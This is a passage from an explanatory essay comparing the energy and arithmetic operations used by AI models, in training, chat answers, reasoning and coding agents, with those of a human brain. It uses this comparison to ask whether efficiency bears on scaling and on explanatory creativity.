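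A better argument for the model is that many people can share it. If a billion people used a model that took 310 GWh to train, each person's share would be 310 watt-hours (Wh), which a brain uses in 15.5 hours. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has about that many users. It also reports that the final training run uses less than a quarter of research and development compute at each of three AI companies, and that experiments and abandoned models use the rest. Including all of this compute could raise each user's share to 1.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) or more, which would run a brain for two and a half days.

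Dividing the energy and computation used to train a model by its number of users makes sense for estimating how much society uses to get the model's answers. It doesn't measure how efficiently the model learned, because the same training would have been needed for a single user.

### The energy in one answer

Google has published the most detailed measurement of energy use by a working chatbot. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, and ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh. Machines kept idle in case of a surge in demand, and overheads such as cooling, used about 0.02 Wh each. A brain uses 0.24 Wh in

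0.24 Wh × 3,600 seconds / 20 watts ≈ 43 seconds,

and a whole body uses it in about nine seconds.

Typing a 250-word answer at 40 words a minute would take a person about six minutes, and their brain would use 2 Wh in that time. A model therefore probably uses less energy than a person on routine questions it can answer well. Google's figure leaves out training, but Ostrovsky's estimate, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, is still only 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot.

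The median is a poor guide to the heaviest uses, but other estimates for ordinary chat are similar. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for a query to a leading model and more than ten times as much for long reasoning and agent tasks.

Elsworth and colleagues also report that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies that it was about 8 Wh a year earlier, or as much as a brain uses in 24 minutes. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to keeping the machines busier. The improvements include activating only part of a large model for each prompt and training small models to imitate large ones. The 33-fold reduction in energy does not show that Gemini became 33 times better at explaining things.

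### Long tasks

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of AI energy use and adjusts them to cover the same equipment. The last column of the table shows how long a 20-watt brain would take to use the same amount of energy.

| Task | Energy (range) | Brain time |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh (0.16–0.99) | 1 minute |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh (1.1–34) | 14 minutes |
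| One task delegated to an agent | 150 Wh (60–290) | 7.5 hours |
| A developer's day of using coding agents | 2,150 Wh (1,200–5,900) | 4.5 days |

The figures for agents come from the logs of only two people. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), one of them, Couch, estimated energy use from the number of tokens. Agents use so much energy because the model re-reads its instructions, the code and the results of earlier steps each time it acts. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that 94.8% of the tokens in agents' software work came from re-reading stored text.

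Bahi lists Couch's rates as 1,950 Wh per million tokens written, 390 Wh per million new tokens read and 39 Wh per million re-read. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones and re-reads 10 million. At Couch's rates, it would use 195 + 156 + 390 = 741 Wh, more than half of it for re-reading. But no company has disclosed how much energy re-reading takes. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who supplied the other logs, allowed for re-reading using 1% to 25% as much energy as reading new text. In this example, that would put the total between 390 and 1,326 Wh. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* gives Hausfather's own median session as about 0.6 kWh, with a range of 0.25 to 1.2 kWh.

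In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the power used by a whole server with two GPUs while it ran an agent based on a model with 27 billion parameters. The agent used an average of 830 Wh to fix one software problem, which is about as much energy as a brain uses in 41 hours. The problems came from a standard set, and an experienced developer could probably fix most of the problems in that set in under an hour each.

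Much of this energy use came from running the server for a single agent, which left the GPUs almost idle while the agent ran tests. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the same model used 87 Wh per problem when it worked on one at a time. Competitors get an average of 12 minutes per problem, in which a brain uses 4 Wh. But when the server handled many chat requests together, it used about 1/32 as much energy per token. At that rate, the model would have used 2.7 Wh per AIME problem, less than a competitor's brain. Long mathematical reasoning would probably use somewhat more energy per token than chat, but the comparison with a brain can still depend on how many requests the server handles at once.

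The largest run with published figures is the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving it. At Couch's rate for writing, that would take about 250 MWh. Around 55 brains would have used the same amount between 2000, when the prize was announced, and 2026. This figure is very rough because OpenAI hasn't said how much energy its unreleased model needs per token. It also leaves out everything the agents read and the work of the mathematicians whose approach they built on.

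### Counting operations

Energy use depends on the machine as well as on the way it learns, so we can separate the two by comparing the number of arithmetic operations. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. His main method starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, and he allows 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and the high ones give 10¹⁷.

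Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, "given the right software", which he says may be very hard to create. He sees a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. He is estimating how much computation would be sufficient, rather than how many operations a brain performs, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

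At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain would perform 6.3 × 10²³ operations in 20 years (about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds). Kimi K2's pretraining used about 5 times as many, and Grok 4's training, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶, used about 800 times as many. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain's total would be 6.3 × 10²⁵, which is 20 times Kimi K2's and one-eighth of Grok 4's.

An H100, the type of chip that trained Llama 3.1 and Grok 4, can perform up to 989 × 10¹² operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training, according to NVIDIA. That is almost exactly Carlsmith's middle figure. One chip has far too little memory to store the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, but a few thousand chips together could store them. Defenders of scaling can interpret this as a sign that hardware is no longer the obstacle. Deutsch could agree and add that the obstacle is not knowing what program to run.

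### Is it the hardware or the method?

Grok 4's training used 88,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in 20 years, partly because it involved more operations and partly because each operation took more energy. How much each factor contributed depends on which of Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computation is right.

| Assumed speed of the brain | Grok 4's operations as a multiple | Its energy per operation as a multiple |
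|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP per second | 79,000 | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 790 | 110 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 8 | 11,000 |

With the middle estimate of the brain's computation, the brain does about 110 times as much computation per joule as the hardware that runs models. The brain's advantage over an H100 at peak speed would be 35 times, and the rest of the gap comes from cooling, other equipment and time when the chips run below full speed. But depending on the estimate, the difference in energy use between people and models could come almost entirely from how they learn or mostly from hardware. Citing the 20-watt brain as proof that models learn badly therefore assumes a particular estimate of how much the brain computes, which neuroscience hasn't settled.

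Brains save energy partly by keeping most nerve cells silent at any moment, a method that engineers understand fairly well. A silent cell uses much less energy than one that is sending signals. A standard neural network uses every parameter to process every token, but developers have partly copied the brain's method. Kimi K2 activates only about 3% of its parameters at a time, and Elsworth and colleagues say that such designs can reduce computation and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100.

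The brain also stores its memories where it uses them. A synapse's strength determines how strongly it passes on a signal, so the brain doesn't have to fetch that information from elsewhere. A GPU keeps parameters in separate memory and has to move them to its processors. Luo and colleagues' model was about 54 gigabytes, and the GPUs had to read nearly all of it to produce each token. When about 20 users share the server, one read can serve them all, which explains much of the saving from handling requests together.

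Engineers can also build chips that, like a brain, keep memory and processing close together. In 2023 Dharmendra Modha and colleagues at IBM described one called NorthPole. On a standard image-recognition task, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with comparable manufacturing technology. Both chips ran the same kind of network, so the saving didn't come from a better understanding of the images.

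### Does energy matter for explanation?

If explanatory creativity depends only on the program, as Deutsch thinks, a system's energy use should be almost no evidence of whether it is creative. The same program would be just as creative on a computer that wasted 99% of its electricity. The brain's 20 watts aren't specific to creativity. Its energy use rises by only a few percent when someone concentrates on a hard task, so Einstein's brain probably used about as much energy while he worked out general relativity as while he daydreamed.

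Defenders of scaling can also point out that inefficient machines may still be affordable. A machine that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would need 200 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $20 an hour, which is less than many people earn.

The number of operations seems more relevant, since a learner with a good explanation might need fewer. But the gap in operations mostly follows from the gap in data, because a model of the same size needs 100,000 times as much compute to read 100,000 times as much text. Citing both gaps against scaling therefore largely counts the same evidence twice.

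Brains seem to use a lot of computation on each example. One training pass over 100 million words, about what a child hears by 13, would take roughly 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations for a model of Kimi K2's size. By that age, a brain running at Carlsmith's middle estimate would have performed 16,000 times as many. Much of that computation goes to seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, but some may help the brain learn more from each experience. This fits the experiments in which models learned more from a fixed amount of text when researchers used extra computation. A machine that learned as a child does might therefore need much less data than today's models, but not much less computation.

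A limited token budget can still rule out some explanations of how a system found its answer. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was 166 pages long, perhaps 100,000 tokens, so the agents could have written about a million complete drafts of that length with their 130 billion tokens. A million blind guesses would have had essentially no chance of succeeding, because there are so many possible texts that long. The agents must therefore have had a good sense of which ideas were worth trying, though the budget doesn't show whether that sense came from understanding or from patterns in earlier proofs. Chollet counts efficiency as part of intelligence, so he would give such budgets more weight than Deutsch would.

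Energy also limits how far anyone can test the scaling view. A training run that used a thousand times as much energy as Grok 4's would need 310 terawatt-hours. Bahi cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that all the world's data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, so that single run would need more than half as much energy as all of them. Better chips and algorithms would reduce the energy needed, and spreading the run over several years would make it easier to supply. If developers still couldn't get enough electricity, we wouldn't know whether a model trained at that scale would have created explanations.
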